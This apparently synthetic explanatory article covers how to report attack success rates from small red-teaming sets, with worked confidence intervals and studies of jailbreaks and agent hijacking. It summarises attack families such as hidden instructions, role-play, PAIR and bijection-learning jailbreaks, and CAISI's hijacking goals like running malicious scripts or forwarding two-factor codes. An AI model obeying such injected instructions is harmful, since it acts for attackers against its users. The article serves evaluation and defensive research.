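# Reporting stratified results from small red-teaming evaluation sets

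## Red-team sets, attacks and strata

Red-teaming an AI system means deliberately attacking it in a test to find out what makes it misbehave. Testers may try to get dangerous instructions or private data out of a chatbot, or they may plant a command in a web page to see whether an AI agent follows it. The attacks they run form a red-team set. Many sets hold a few dozen attacks, and people reporting the results often split them further by kind of attack, model, topic, or the setting in which the system works. Some groups then hold only three or four attacks, and there is more than one statistically defensible way to report results for groups that small.

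Red teaming began in military war-gaming, where red teams had to think like the enemy and expose weak points in operational plans, according to *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026). In *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems*, Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) quote the definition in the 2023 US executive order on AI: "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system". They distinguish manual work, in which people write the prompts and assess the answers, from automated work, in which an AI model or a template generates the attacks. Teams also combine the two, with people writing a first batch of prompts and a model generating more from it. Most work in the literature is now automated. Of the 228 red-teaming exercises and methods that Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) collected in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming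 Instructions*, 190 were automated and 38 manual.

Red-teamers traditionally looked for examples of failure. One successful attack proves that a system can fail in a certain way, even if the set is small. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) observe in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that developers and researchers increasingly turn the results into rates, and use the rates to argue that one system is safer than another or one attack method stronger. These comparisons depend a good deal on the size of the set.

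### Why hand-made sets are small

Expert red-teaming takes a lot of staff time and money. Ahmad and colleagues add that it exposes people to harmful material and requires more knowledge as models improve, because the person checking an answer about virology, for example, must be able to tell whether it is dangerous. Red-teaming also takes more effort as models get better at resisting attacks.

Two OpenAI campaigns illustrate the scale of developers' red-teaming. For ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that browses the web and carries out tasks, OpenAI recruited 16 experienced red-teamers with PhDs relevant to biosafety. They made 179 submissions: 110 that they believed showed unsafe behaviour, and 69 that they thought safe but worth a second look. Sixteen of the 179 exceeded the company's internal thresholds for biological risk. For GPT-5, OpenAI had two outside groups spend two weeks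 on prompt injection, or planting instructions in material that the system reads. The groups reported 47 findings, of which 10 were notable.

Neither pair of numbers gives a success rate. Sixteen of 179 is 9%, but the biosafety experts made a submission when they thought they had something to show, so the 179 submissions leave out attempts that produced nothing. The 47 findings also leave out unsuccessful attempts. Calculating a success rate requires a record of every attempt the testers made, including the failures.

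Automated testing can produce much larger groups. Microsoft's red team, whose work on GPT-5 OpenAI also describes, scaled its stress tests to almost a million adversarial conversations in 18 areas of harm, or roughly 50,000 per area on average. Groups of three or four attacks occur mainly when people write the attacks by hand.

### What one result records

A usable record of one result has five parts: the attack, its goal, the model, the attempts and the verdict.

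An attack is one distinct design aimed at one goal, such as a particular piece of role-play meant to extract a particular forbidden answer. Each run of the attack is an attempt, which produces one response or, with an agent, one episode. Running the attack again adds an attempt but doesn't change the number of attacks (attacks that closely resemble one another are harder to count). The attempt budget is the number of tries the testers allow before they count an attack as failed. The judge decides whether an attempt succeeded, and can be a person, a simple rule such as a keyword search, or another AI model.

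Chouldechova and colleagues put this in symbols for jailbreaks, which are attacks meant to make a model comply with a request that its developer trained it to refuse. Write *P* for the plain harmful request, which is the goal. The attack is a transformation *τ* that turns *P* into a different prompt *τ(P)*. The system *L* answers with a response *R = L(τ(P))*. The judge *J* takes the response together with the original request and returns 1 for success or 0 for failure. For *n* attacks with one attempt each, the attack success rate is then

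(1/*n*) × the sum of *J*(*L*(*τᵢ*(*Pᵢ*)); *Pᵢ*) over all *n* attacks.

The judge scores the response against *P*, what the attacker wanted, rather than the disguised wording. A long, compliant answer that misses this goal should therefore count as a failed attack.

Ahmad and colleagues mention that red-teamers also record the full prompt and response or conversation, the category of the finding, a risk level on a fixed scale, and notes on how they arrived at that level. Feffer and colleagues also recommend that teams disclose the instructions they gave the attackers, and they support this with an experiment. They kept the attacking model and its method fixed, changed only the instructions, and ran 22,500 automated attacks against five models. Success rates were higher when the instructions included examples of harm and lower when they included explicit definitions of harm. So a success rate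 depends partly on the attackers' instructions, regardless of sample size.

### Rates, strata, cells and intervals

The attack success rate is the number of successes divided by the number of attacks. It is clearest written as *k* of *n*, as in "5 of 20", with a statement of what *n* counts, since some authors divide by attempts and others by goals.

A stratum is one group in a breakdown of the results, such as all the role-play attacks or all the attacks on one topic. A cell is one entry in a results table, for one stratum and either one model or one group from a second breakdown. Each further split of the attacks multiplies the number of cells and leaves fewer attacks in each.

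A 95% interval is a range reported with the observed success rate of a set of attacks. The true rate is the share that would succeed in an unlimited supply of attacks of the same kind. If a team repeated the whole exercise many times with fresh attacks of that kind, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate. Other things equal, fewer attacks give a wider interval.

An interval's width depends on what the method treats as repeatable. In its capability tests for GPT-5, OpenAI resampled the model's attempts at each problem, and it warned that the resulting intervals can be too narrow for very small datasets because they do not fully capture the differences between problems. The same method could produce intervals that are too narrow for a red-team set with few attacks and many attempts at each.

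Four breakdowns are common.

The first way to split results is by attack family, a group of attacks that work in the same way. Chu and colleagues, whose evaluation Chouldechova and colleagues re-examine, compared 17 jailbreak methods on 8 models, so a table of methods against models has 136 cells. They used 160 harmful requests, ten for each of 16 categories of forbidden use, so splitting a cell by category leaves only ten requests per category.

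To break results down by model, evaluators run the same kind of attack against several systems. In a post on its defences against prompt injection, Anthropic reported attack success rates for four Claude models with improved safeguards, from 1.4% for Opus 4.5 to 2.4% for Haiku 4.5. Each rate was based on roughly 2,200 to 3,200 attempts. These were not distinct attacks, because the automated attacker had 100 tries in each test environment.

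Others split by the topic of the harmful request. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports separately on jailbreaks about biology, violence and cybersecurity, with a 95% interval beside each figure. AI models wrote these attacks. Each figure is the share of attacks that the model refused, so the attack success rate is 100% minus that figure.

The last breakdown is by scenario, the setting in which the system is deployed. VentureBeat compared two settings for Claude Opus 4.6, using Anthropic's results from February 2026. In a constrained coding environment, prompt injection failed in all 200 attempts. In a system that operated a graphical interface without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt. For the newer Claude Opus 5, The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack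 succeeded in any of 129 browser scenarios. Anthropic still assesses coding, computer use and browser use separately for that model.

### An invented example: sixty attacks

The following example and its numbers are invented. A team writes sixty attacks by hand and, for simplicity, runs each once against model A. Seventeen succeed, which is 28%. The attacks belong to six families, which the table lists from highest to lowest success rate.

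| Family | Mechanism | Successes against model A | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| False authority | The attacker claims a rank or a permission | 2 of 4 | 50% |
| Gradual escalation | A harmless conversation moves step by step towards the goal | 3 of 7 | 43% |
| Hidden instructions | A document that the model reads contains commands | 6 of 16 | 38% |
| Role-play | The attacker asks the model to speak as a character | 5 of 20 | 25% |
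| Encoded text | The request arrives in a code or cipher | 1 of 10 | 10% |
| Translation | The request arrives in another language | 0 of 3 | 0% |
| All families | | 17 of 60 | 28% |

The team then runs the same sixty attacks against model B. Eight succeed (13%), all of which had also succeeded against model A. So nine attacks worked on A alone, none worked on B alone, and 43 worked on neither. Although both models faced the same attacks, each of the six families contains different attacks, and some families may have easier goals than others.

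The table does not reliably rank the mechanisms, because the highest and lowest success rates come from the two smallest families. False authority succeeded in two of four attacks (50%) and translation in none of three, while the two largest families, with 20 and 16 attacks, fall in the middle. If one of the successful false-authority attacks had failed, that family's rate would have dropped to 25%, level with role-play. If one translation attack had succeeded, translation's rate would have risen to 33%, above role-play's. Changing one result among the 20 role-play attacks would move that family's rate by only five percentage points.

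The family sizes depend on how many attacks the team wrote. There are three translation attacks, for example, because the team wrote three. The sixty attacks are not a random sample of all the attacks that people might try, so the order of the families may not be a finding about mechanisms.

### Describing, estimating and ranking

The answer depends on which statement the team wants to make. Three candidates, all from the same table:

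- "Two of the four false-authority attacks succeeded against model A, and none of the three translation attacks did." This describes what happened in the set.
- "About half of all false-authority attacks would succeed against model A." This estimates the true rate.
- "False authority works better against model A than translation." This ranks the two families.

The description holds at any size, provided the judge got the seven verdicts right. The estimate also covers attacks the team never wrote, so the team has to say which attacks it means and how far off the figure could be. With four attacks, it could be very far off. The ranking requires the two true rates to differ in the stated direction. It also requires the two families to be comparable. If the translation attacks had the harder goals, their failure may have little to do with translation.

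Chouldechova and colleagues similarly distinguish between descriptive, inferential and evaluative claims, using a medical trial as an example. Suppose 65% of the patients on a new treatment are alive after three years, against 40% on the standard one. This is certain as a description of those patients. The claim that the new treatment would keep more patients alive in general is an inference about people who were not in the trial. The claim that the treatment is superior is an evaluation, which also depends on whether three-year survival is the right measure, given side effects and cost. "Works better" in the ranking sentence likewise combines an inference about two rates with an assumption that the success rate is what makes one kind of attack better than another. An attack that rarely succeeds but yields far more dangerous material might deserve the higher rank.

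There are three views on how the team should report its six families. The first is that it should break the results down by family, model, topic and scenario, because a single figure of 28% doesn't show where the system is weak. The second is that it should report the small families only as counts and descriptions of cases, without percentages or ranking. The third is that it should estimate all the families together in one statistical model, a technique called partial pooling. This moves the estimates for small families towards the overall rate, so translation would come out above 0% and false authority below 50%.

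## The case for breaking results down by family, model, topic and scenario

An overall attack success rate can look tolerable even when one part of a system fails every time. Barocas, Guo and colleagues (2021) give an example in *Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems*. If a test set has 90 cases from group A and 10 from group B, a system that gets every A case right and every B case wrong still scores 90% overall. Disaggregated evaluation avoids this problem by measuring and reporting performance separately for each group.

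Barocas and colleagues write about groups of people, and one of their main examples is Gender Shades, a study of three commercial programs that classify faces by gender. The programs made more errors on women with darker skin than on either women or darker-skinned people overall, so separate tables for gender and skin tone would still have understated the problem. The study led the companies to address the disparities.

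The argument is stronger for red-teaming, because attackers choose their attacks. An average over six attack families describes an attacker who picks a family without regard to what works. A real attacker who finds a family that works will keep using it, so the success rate of the most effective family can matter more than the average.

### Inside an average of 57%

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that tests AI systems, ran into this problem with AI agents. Its *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* (January 2025) covers what CAISI calls agent hijacking, in which prompt injection makes an agent abandon the user's task for the attacker's. CAISI used AgentDojo, an open-source framework from ETH Zurich that simulates an office workspace, a travel service, the messaging program Slack and a bank. The agent ran on the October 2024 version of Claude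 3.5 Sonnet, which had done well against AgentDojo's existing attacks.

CAISI's staff and red-teamers from the UK AI Security Institute developed new attacks on a random subset of the workspace tasks, then tested them on workspace tasks they had held back. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time and the strongest new one 81%, so an average of old and new attacks would not have described either group accurately. The new attacks also worked in the other three environments.

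CAISI then looked at five things an attacker might want the agent to do:

- send a harmless email to a stranger
- download and run a malicious script
- forward a two-factor authentication code
- send personalised phishing emails to everyone the user is meeting that day
- steal and delete the user's five largest files, then send a ransom note

The average success rate across the five goals was 57%. That average could come from five goals at 57% each, or from four at 71% and one at zero. CAISI found large differences between the goals. The malicious script had a high success rate and could enable many further attacks. The file theft had a low success rate, but CAISI warns against dismissing it, since one success would do far more damage than a stray email. It therefore advises evaluators to analyse each goal separately as well as reporting the average.

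Repeated attempts also revealed differences between attacks. When CAISI tried each attack 25 times, the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%. If every attempt had an independent 57% chance of success, practically every attack would have succeeded at least once. About a fifth evidently failed all 25 times, which the single-attempt average could not have shown. These figures come from one model that is now two years old, so they are weak evidence about current rates.

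### By attack family

A developer can use results by family to decide which kind of attack to work on next, since a filter that catches commands in documents may do nothing against role-play. A regulator could use the same results to check that a developer has tested the methods attackers currently favour.

Attacks in one family can differ greatly. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, ask researchers to report a success rate for every variant they tested. They ran two adjustable jailbreak methods on 100 harmful requests. They tested nine variants of PAIR, in which a second AI model keeps rewriting the request in response to the target's answers. These variants combined three styles of persuasion with one, two or three rounds of rewriting. Maple and colleagues also tested 36 variants of bijection learning, in which the attacker teaches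 the target a code and then sends the request in that code. These differed in how much of the alphabet the code changed and how many examples the target saw.

| Method and target model | Best variant | Mean of all variants | Requests that at least one variant got through |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR, Mistral-7B | 69% | 39.7% | 88% |
| PAIR, Qwen3-0.6B | 75% | 51.6% | 93% |
| Bijection learning, Mistral-7B | 81% | 15.9% | 100% |
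| Bijection learning, Qwen3-0.6B | 52% | 7.1% | 85% |
| Bijection learning, Llama-3.1-8B | 17% | 2.7% | 43% |

The last column is what Maple and colleagues call union coverage. It exceeds the best variant's rate because different variants succeed on different requests. They also propose a variant sensitivity measure:

(best rate − mean rate) / best rate.

This measure is 0 when all variants do equally well and approaches 1 when only one of them works. On Mistral-7B, it is (69 − 39.7)/69, or 0.42, for PAIR and 0.80 for bijection learning.

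According to the paper, the best variant's rate is worth reporting because it shows what an attacker can do, but an attacker who tries several variants reaches more requests than the best one alone. The sensitivity measure is harder to interpret because it depends on which variants the researchers include. On Mistral-7B, six of the 36 bijection variants share the most successful alphabet setting, and their rates run from 49% to 81%. The measure drops from 0.80 to 0.19 when it is computed over those six alone. That setting, as the paper defines it, leaves all 26 letters unchanged, so the strongest variants of this "encoding" attack do not encode anything, which shows that a family's name may not describe what makes its attacks work.

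Attack families also have no natural boundaries. For example, PAIR's persuasion styles include both role-play and appeals to authority, which are separate families in the invented set of sixty attacks.

This matters a good deal for families of three or four variants. On Mistral-7B, 27 of the 36 bijection variants succeeded on 17% of requests or fewer. A tester who picked four variants at random would have about a 30% chance of drawing all four from those 27, and could then easily conclude that the family was weak. The evidence covers only two methods and three small open models. Maple and colleagues did not test the leading commercial models because of the cost.

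### By model

Buyers need results by model to choose between products, and developers need them to see whether a new version is worse than the last. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people tried to hijack agents running on 13 models. The organisers wrote 41 scenarios, each with a user's task, a place for the attacker's text and a harmful action the attack had to cause. In most scenarios, the attack also had to leave the user unaware that anything had gone wrong. Participants made 271,588 attempts, of which 8,648 succeeded.

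Attacks succeeded at least once against every model, with success rates ranging from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Of the 37 scenarios that counted towards the final results, attackers succeeded against Opus in 13 and against Gemini in all 37. CAISI's own account of the competition, *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, argues that comparisons like this can inform users about the risks of the models they might adopt.

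The models did not face the same attacks, though. Participants chose what to attack and could switch at any time, and the 50 most active accounted for about 88% of the activity. The organisers hid the models' names to limit favouritism, and most models drew a similar number of attackers. The organisers also took up to 2,679 attacks that had succeeded against at least one model and ran them against every model. Opus again had the lowest attack success rate, at 2.5%. Gemini 2.5 Pro, previously last, had a rate of 45%, lower than Qwen3 VL 235B at 53% and Nova 1 Premier at 51%. This sample is also biased, since 344 of its attacks had originally succeeded against Gemini and only 44 against Opus.

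Model rankings can also change with the kind of attack. In *Proprietary Problems*, a study for Cisco, Conley and Chang (2026) tested 15 closed models with 30,090 single prompts and 6,986 attacks in longer conversations, where the attacker could adapt to the model's answers. Attacks on Gemini 3 Pro succeeded 18% of the time with single prompts and 73% of the time in conversations. For Amazon's Nova 2 Lite, the rate fell from 34% to 8%, the lowest conversational rate of the 15. A buyer who saw only the single-prompt results would have ranked these two models in the wrong order for a product that holds conversations.

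A model's name may not identify the system well enough either. Grok 4.1 Fast had a conversational rate of 88% with its reasoning mode off and 43% with it on. Cisco tested the models without the filters and system instructions that a finished product usually has. In Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds*, Chang says such guardrails reduce the risk but do not eliminate it. A table of results by model should therefore state the version, settings and any safeguards for each row.

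### By topic

Some failures are much worse than others, and the topic of a request is a rough guide to how bad a failure would be. A regulator concerned with biological weapons needs the biology results whatever the average is. A developer can use the same breakdown by topic to decide where to add safety training.

But a topic's rate also depends on how challenging its attacks are. In Cisco's conversations, attacks about murder succeeded 46 times in 75 and attacks about bomb threats 2 times in 54. Conley and Chang caution that their team deliberately chose challenging prompts for some sensitive subjects, including violence, so high rates there reflect the choice of prompts as well as the models. Topics can also distort a table by family if one family contains the easier topics.

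Topic labels can be too broad to separate minor harms from serious ones. All five of CAISI's goals, which range from a harmless email to a ransom note, could go under "agent hijacking". If the decision depends on severity, it is better to label severity directly.

### By scenario

A company that uses an AI model only to write code has little use for an attack success rate averaged over coding, shopping and email. Dziemian and colleagues group their scenarios into three settings. Over all the models, attacks succeeded in 4.82% of attempts on agents that call software tools, 3.13% on agents that operate a screen with mouse and keyboard, and 2.51% on agents that write code.

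These averages don't hold for every model. Claude Opus 4.5 was more vulnerable in computer use (1.1%) than in tool use (0.6%), and the paper calls it the only model for which tool use was not the weakest setting. But the paper's figures for Gemini 2.5 Pro show the same reversal, with 16.2% in computer use and 8.9% in tool use. The average for computer use would have badly misled a company planning to let Gemini operate a screen.

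The organisers also built the scenarios differently across settings. They based the coding scenarios on real transcripts, while an AI model simulated some of the tool outputs in the tool-use scenarios. Dziemian and colleagues suspect that the realistic transcripts resemble the models' safety training and that this may explain the low rate for coding. If so, part of the gap between settings comes from how the scenarios were built. There were also only eight computer-use scenarios, against 18 for tool use and 15 for coding, and even tens of thousands of attempts cannot show how the models would do in a new one.

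### Same attacks or different attacks

An advantage of breaking results down by model is that testers can run every attack on every model and compare the results with a paired test. Differences in attack difficulty therefore cannot explain why nine of the sixty invented attacks worked only on model A and none worked only on model B.

Families can't be compared this way, because each attack belongs to only one family. In statistical terms, attacks are crossed with models but nested within families. A gap between two families therefore always combines the effects of the mechanism and of the particular attacks the team wrote.

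A team can reduce the problem by pursuing the same ten goals through each mechanism, so that the families at least share their goals. Some attacks can also be reused across scenarios. For example, CAISI could reuse its workspace attacks in the banking and travel environments. But an attack that relies on an image cannot run on a model that reads only text.

### When a breakdown deserves its own table

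A breakdown should inform a decision, so someone should be able to say beforehand what they would do differently if one row came out much worse than another. Conley and Chang give the example of holding a release for review if the success rate for any of the three most effective prompt techniques rises by more than three percentage points. A breakdown that nobody would act on can go in an appendix.

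The team should fix the labels before it sees the results, because a team that tries enough groupings will find a striking difference by chance. In the hijacking competition, the researchers defined the strategies afterwards. An AI model tagged the submissions, and further automated sorting and a manual check reduced the tags to 27 strategies. The researchers then assigned about four strategies to each attempt. Success rates by strategy ran from 1.6% to 4.3%, but these groups overlap heavily and are not separate strata. They are useful for finding ideas to test. Barocas and colleagues similarly distinguish exploratory evaluations, which look for possible problems, from confirmatory ones, which test a stated hypothesis under careful controls. They consider most well-known disaggregated evaluations exploratory.

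Two people working independently should also assign the same labels. Barocas and colleagues point out that even a visible property like short hair needs a definition of "short". Attack families are harder to define. For example, an attacker who claims to be the system's administrator is using false authority, but is arguably also playing a role.

To check agreement, two people can label all sixty attacks without seeing the results or each other's labels. Suppose they agree on 51, or 85%. Some of that is luck, which a common statistic called Cohen's kappa corrects for:

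κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

If both people use each of the six labels as often as it appears in the table, they would agree on 23% of attacks by chance, and κ is (0.85 − 0.23)/(1 − 0.23), or about 0.8. Many researchers would call that good, but a small family's success rate can still be in doubt. Suppose the second person would move two of the four false-authority attacks to role-play. False authority would fall from 2 of 4 to 0 of 2 if those two attacks had succeeded, or rise to 2 of 2 if they had failed. Role-play would change much less, from 5 of 20 to either 7 of 22 or 5 of 22. Teams should check agreement for each family and write down a rule for attacks that fit two labels.

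Finally, each row needs enough attacks to support the claim the team wants to make. The number depends on the claim, since one successful attack proves that a weakness exists, but ranking two families takes far more attacks. Conley and Chang left a sixth strategy family out of their comparison because it had too few attacks per model. If the team counts the attacks in each planned row before testing starts, it has time to write more for the rows that a decision depends on.

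### The cost of crossing breakdowns

Gender Shades shows why it helps to combine two breakdowns, since the worst error rates appeared only when results were split by both gender and skin tone. Similarly, a model might usually resist both role-play and biology requests, yet fail when a biology request is made through role-play.

Each further breakdown leaves fewer attacks per cell. Sixty attacks over six families leave ten per family on average, and splitting each family by five topics makes 30 cells with an average of two attacks each. The real distribution would be less even, because the three translation attacks can fill at most three of their five cells. With two attacks, a cell's observed rate can only be 0%, 50% or 100%. Even if every cell had exactly two attacks and the same true rate of 28%, about 15 of the 30 cells would show 0%, and about two would show 100%.

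Even a large evaluation can have few conversations in each subgroup. Cisco's 6,986 attacks took place in 1,456 conversations, averaging about 4.8 attacks each. Split evenly, that is about 97 conversations for each of the 15 models, and about 19 for each combination of a model and one of the five strategy families. Each combination would have about 93 attacks, but attacks within a conversation build on one another, so the conversation is the safer unit to count. At a success rate of 25%, the formula that Conley and Chang use gives a 95% interval of about ±19 percentage points for 19 conversations and ±9 points for 93 attacks.

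That is enough to support some of their findings. Within each strategy family, the most and least vulnerable models were 80 to 89 points apart, a gap that small cells are unlikely to explain. The cells are too small, though, to rank the eight models whose overall conversational rates lay between 8% and 16%. Cells for each combination of model and topic are smaller still, and most contain five attacks. Conley and Chang put these results in an appendix and tell readers to treat them as leads for further testing.

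Automatically generating attacks still leaves too few cases per category if designers add categories as fast as attacks. *AutoRedClaw* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) sorts 330 machine-generated cases for personal AI assistants with long-term memory into nine risks and twelve attack strategies, which makes 108 pairings with about three cases each. The categories help steer the generator towards neglected kinds of attack, which needs only a case or two per pairing, but comparing success rates between pairings would need many more.

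A team that cares about one combination, such as role-play attacks on biology, should therefore plan for it by writing perhaps twenty such attacks, and report the other breakdowns one at a time.

### The risk of over-reading

The main objection to breaking results down this way is that readers will read too much into the tables. Once a report lists six families with percentages, people will rank them, and a warning in the notes is unlikely to stop them. Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, argue that even careful readers can go wrong, because a difference between groups may come from how the data were selected. They recommend stating assumptions about causes and adjusting for other differences between the groups. Barocas and colleagues describe a US government evaluation in which face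 recognition systems failed to match photos of Asian people more often than photos of Black or white people, but the pairs of photos also differed in how much time had passed between them.

The objection is a good reason to leave out many tables, especially those that cross two or more categories, but a weaker reason to publish only the average, because people read too much into averages too. A reader who sees an average of 28% may assume that every kind of attack succeeds about that often, and nothing in the report would correct the mistake.

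Dropping only the small groups also loses information. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (2024) notes that evaluators tend to exclude groups that are too small or merge them into a catch-all "other", even when their members have little in common. In the invented set, an "other" row for false authority and translation would show 2 successes in 7 attacks. Readers could not see that both successes came from false authority, or that the team had tried only three attacks in translation.

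## The case for reporting small strata as counts and cases

On the second view, the team should write that two of the four false-authority attacks succeeded and all three translation attacks failed, and describe the successes that matter. The statistical argument for leaving out percentages is that, with so few attacks, the true success rate could fall anywhere in a very wide range. A second argument comes from security practice, where one working attack is a finding in itself and a percentage adds little.

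### Why the usual error bar fails

The usual 95% interval for a success rate *p* observed in *n* attacks is

*p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*).

The square root is the standard error, which estimates how much the observed rate would vary if the team repeated the exercise with fresh attacks. Statisticians call the result a Wald interval. It works well with thousands of attacks, but it gives strange results for the invented families. Encoded text, with 1 success in 10, gets an interval from −9% to 29%. False authority, with 2 in 4, gets 1% to 99%. For translation, with 0 in 3, the standard error is √(0 × 1/3) = 0, so the interval runs from 0% to 0%, as if three failed attacks were enough to prove that no translation attack works.

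The formula goes wrong for two reasons. First, it assumes that the observed rate follows a bell curve, which the central limit theorem justifies only for many independent observations. Four attacks can produce only five rates (0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100%), too few to approximate a bell curve. Second, the formula calculates the standard error from the observed rate as if it were the true rate. When the observed rate is 0% or 100%, the estimated standard error is zero.

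Bootstrapping, which means drawing repeated samples from the observed results, has the same weakness. Every sample drawn from three failures consists of three failures.

### The Wilson interval

The Wilson interval, which dates from 1927, avoids the second mistake. For each possible true rate, it uses the standard error that would apply if that rate were correct, and it keeps the rate if the observed result lies within 1.96 of those standard errors. Solving the resulting quadratic equation, with *z* = 1.96, gives

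centre = (*p* + *z*²/2*n*) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

half-width = *z* / (1 + *z*²/*n*) × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²).

For false authority, *p* is 0.5, *n* is 4 and *z*² is about 3.84:

1. *z*²/*n* is 0.96 and *z*²/2*n* is 0.48, so the centre is (0.5 + 0.48)/1.96 = 0.5.
2. Under the square root, *p*(1 − *p*)/*n* is 0.0625 and *z*²/4*n*² is 0.06. They add up to 0.1225, whose square root is 0.35.
3. The factor in front is 1.96/1.96 = 1, so the half-width is 0.35.

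The interval is 15% to 85%. With no successes, the upper limit simplifies to *z*²/(*n* + *z*²). For translation, this is 3.84/6.84, or 56%.

### Exact and Beta intervals

The Clopper-Pearson interval, often called exact, is calculated directly from the probability of each possible count. The lower limit is the true rate at which *k* or more successes would have a 2.5% probability, and the upper limit is the rate at which *k* or fewer would. Software finds these limits as the 2.5% point of the Beta(*k*, *n* − *k* + 1) distribution and the 97.5% point of Beta(*k* + 1, *n* − *k*). With no successes the lower limit is 0, and with no failures the upper limit is 1. The intervals are guaranteed to contain the true rate at least 95% of the time, but they are usually wider than necessary.

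| Family | Result | Usual formula | Wilson | Exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False authority | 2 of 4 | 1 to 99% | 15 to 85% | 7 to 93% |
| Gradual escalation | 3 of 7 | 6 to 80% | 16 to 75% | 10 to 82% |
| Hidden instructions | 6 of 16 | 14 to 61% | 18 to 61% | 15 to 65% |
| Role-play | 5 of 20 | 6 to 44% | 11 to 47% | 9 to 49% |
| Encoded text | 1 of 10 | −9 to 29% | 2 to 40% | 0.3 to 45% |
| Translation | 0 of 3 | 0 to 0% | 0 to 56% | 0 to 71% |

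All six Wilson intervals contain every rate from 19% to 40%, including the overall rate of 28%. The results are therefore compatible with six equally effective mechanisms, although this overlap does not prove that the true rates are equal. Even the largest family, with 20 attacks, has an interval 36 percentage points wide.

A third method is Bayesian. It starts from a prior, which is an assumption about how likely each true rate is before the test, and updates it with the results. If every rate from 0% to 100% is equally likely at the start, the updated distribution is Beta(*k* + 1, *n* − *k* + 1), and the interval is its middle 95%. For 2 of 4 this gives 15% to 85%, almost the same as Wilson. For 0 of 3 it gives 0.6% to 60%. Unlike the intervals from the other methods, this one has a 95% probability of containing the true rate, given the prior. A team that considers high rates unlikely for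 a well-defended model could choose another prior, but with three attacks that choice would largely determine the interval.

### How often the intervals are right

The choice of interval method matters when a stratum is small. Suppose the true attack success rate is 20% and the team writes three attacks. All three fail 51% of the time, and the usual formula then gives an interval from 0% to 0%, which misses the true rate. It also misses in the rare case where all three succeed, so its "95%" interval contains the true rate only 48% of the time. The Wilson interval contains it 90% of the time and the exact interval 99%.

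Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, ran a much broader comparison. They drew 100 true success rates at random between 0% and 100%. For each rate, they simulated 200 test sets at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 items), or 80,000 sets in total. They then calculated intervals by several methods and counted how many contained the true rate. They repeated the procedure five times to check that the results did not depend on luck.

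Intervals from the usual formula and the bootstrap contained the true rate much less often than their stated confidence level. Even at 100 items, the usual 95% interval contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. The Wilson and Bayesian intervals came close to the stated level at every size, and the exact interval was too wide. On real results from a 20-question test of tool use and a 15-question mathematics competition, the usual formula gave some models intervals of zero width and others intervals that extended below 0% or above 100%.

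The design favours the Bayesian method somewhat, because the true rates were drawn from the same even spread that the method assumes. Bowyer and colleagues therefore repeated the simulation with true rates clustered around particular values, including 17%, which is closer to what a tester might expect from a defended model. The Bayesian intervals became too wide in the smallest sets, which is a safer error than being too narrow. Bowyer and colleagues recommend either the Wilson or the Bayesian interval for a single success rate.

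These methods correct the arithmetic, but they still assume that the attacks were drawn independently from a larger pool. If three of the four false-authority attacks are rewordings of one idea, even an interval of 15% to 85% is too narrow. Supporters of counts would say that "2 of 4" avoids this assumption because it only describes the attacks that were run. An interval can still help readers who would otherwise treat 2 of 4 as evidence of a rate near 50%.

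### When no attack succeeds

Zero is the easiest small-sample result to misread, because "0%" seems to show that the model has no problem. A zero result needs a one-sided upper bound to show how high the true rate could be.

Suppose that each attack in a family has the same chance *p* of success, independently of the others. All *n* attacks then fail with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The bound is the rate at which this probability drops to 5%:

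(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

If none of 3 attacks succeeds, the one-sided 95% upper bound on the success rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/3), or 63%. The bound is 26% for 0 of 10 and 10% for 0 of 30. Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, the bound is close to 3/*n* for larger sets, an approximation statisticians call the rule of three. It gives 30% for ten attacks and 10% for thirty, but a useless 100% for three. Getting the bound below 1% takes 299 attacks without a success.

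The 63% bound for translation differs from the 56% and 71% in the table because each was calculated differently. Wilson's 56% is an approximation. The exact interval's 71% allows a 2.5% chance of error at the upper end, while the 63% bound allows 5%. A report should therefore name its method. All three figures are above 50%, the observed rate for false authority, so three failures are no evidence that translation is the weaker mechanism.

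Developers may want to cite a zero in a safety case, a structured argument that a system's risk is acceptably low. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) gives red-teaming a central role in safety cases but notes that teams sometimes miss vulnerabilities. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that finding no risks does not mean the risks are low, particularly when the red team had limited access or resources. The bound on the success rate applies only to attacks like those the team wrote, and a better-equipped team might write different ones. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026), which derives formulas for rare failures, separates the gaps in evidence that more data can close from those it cannot.

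FAR.AI, a non-profit that researches AI security, reported zeros more informatively on the leaderboard it launched in July 2026. It looked for universal jailbreaks, which it defined as attacks that succeed on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain such as biology or cybersecurity. Its testers combined more than 60 publicly documented techniques into 1,000 random attacks and 500 expert-guided ones for each of four models. They found 448 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5, 249 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

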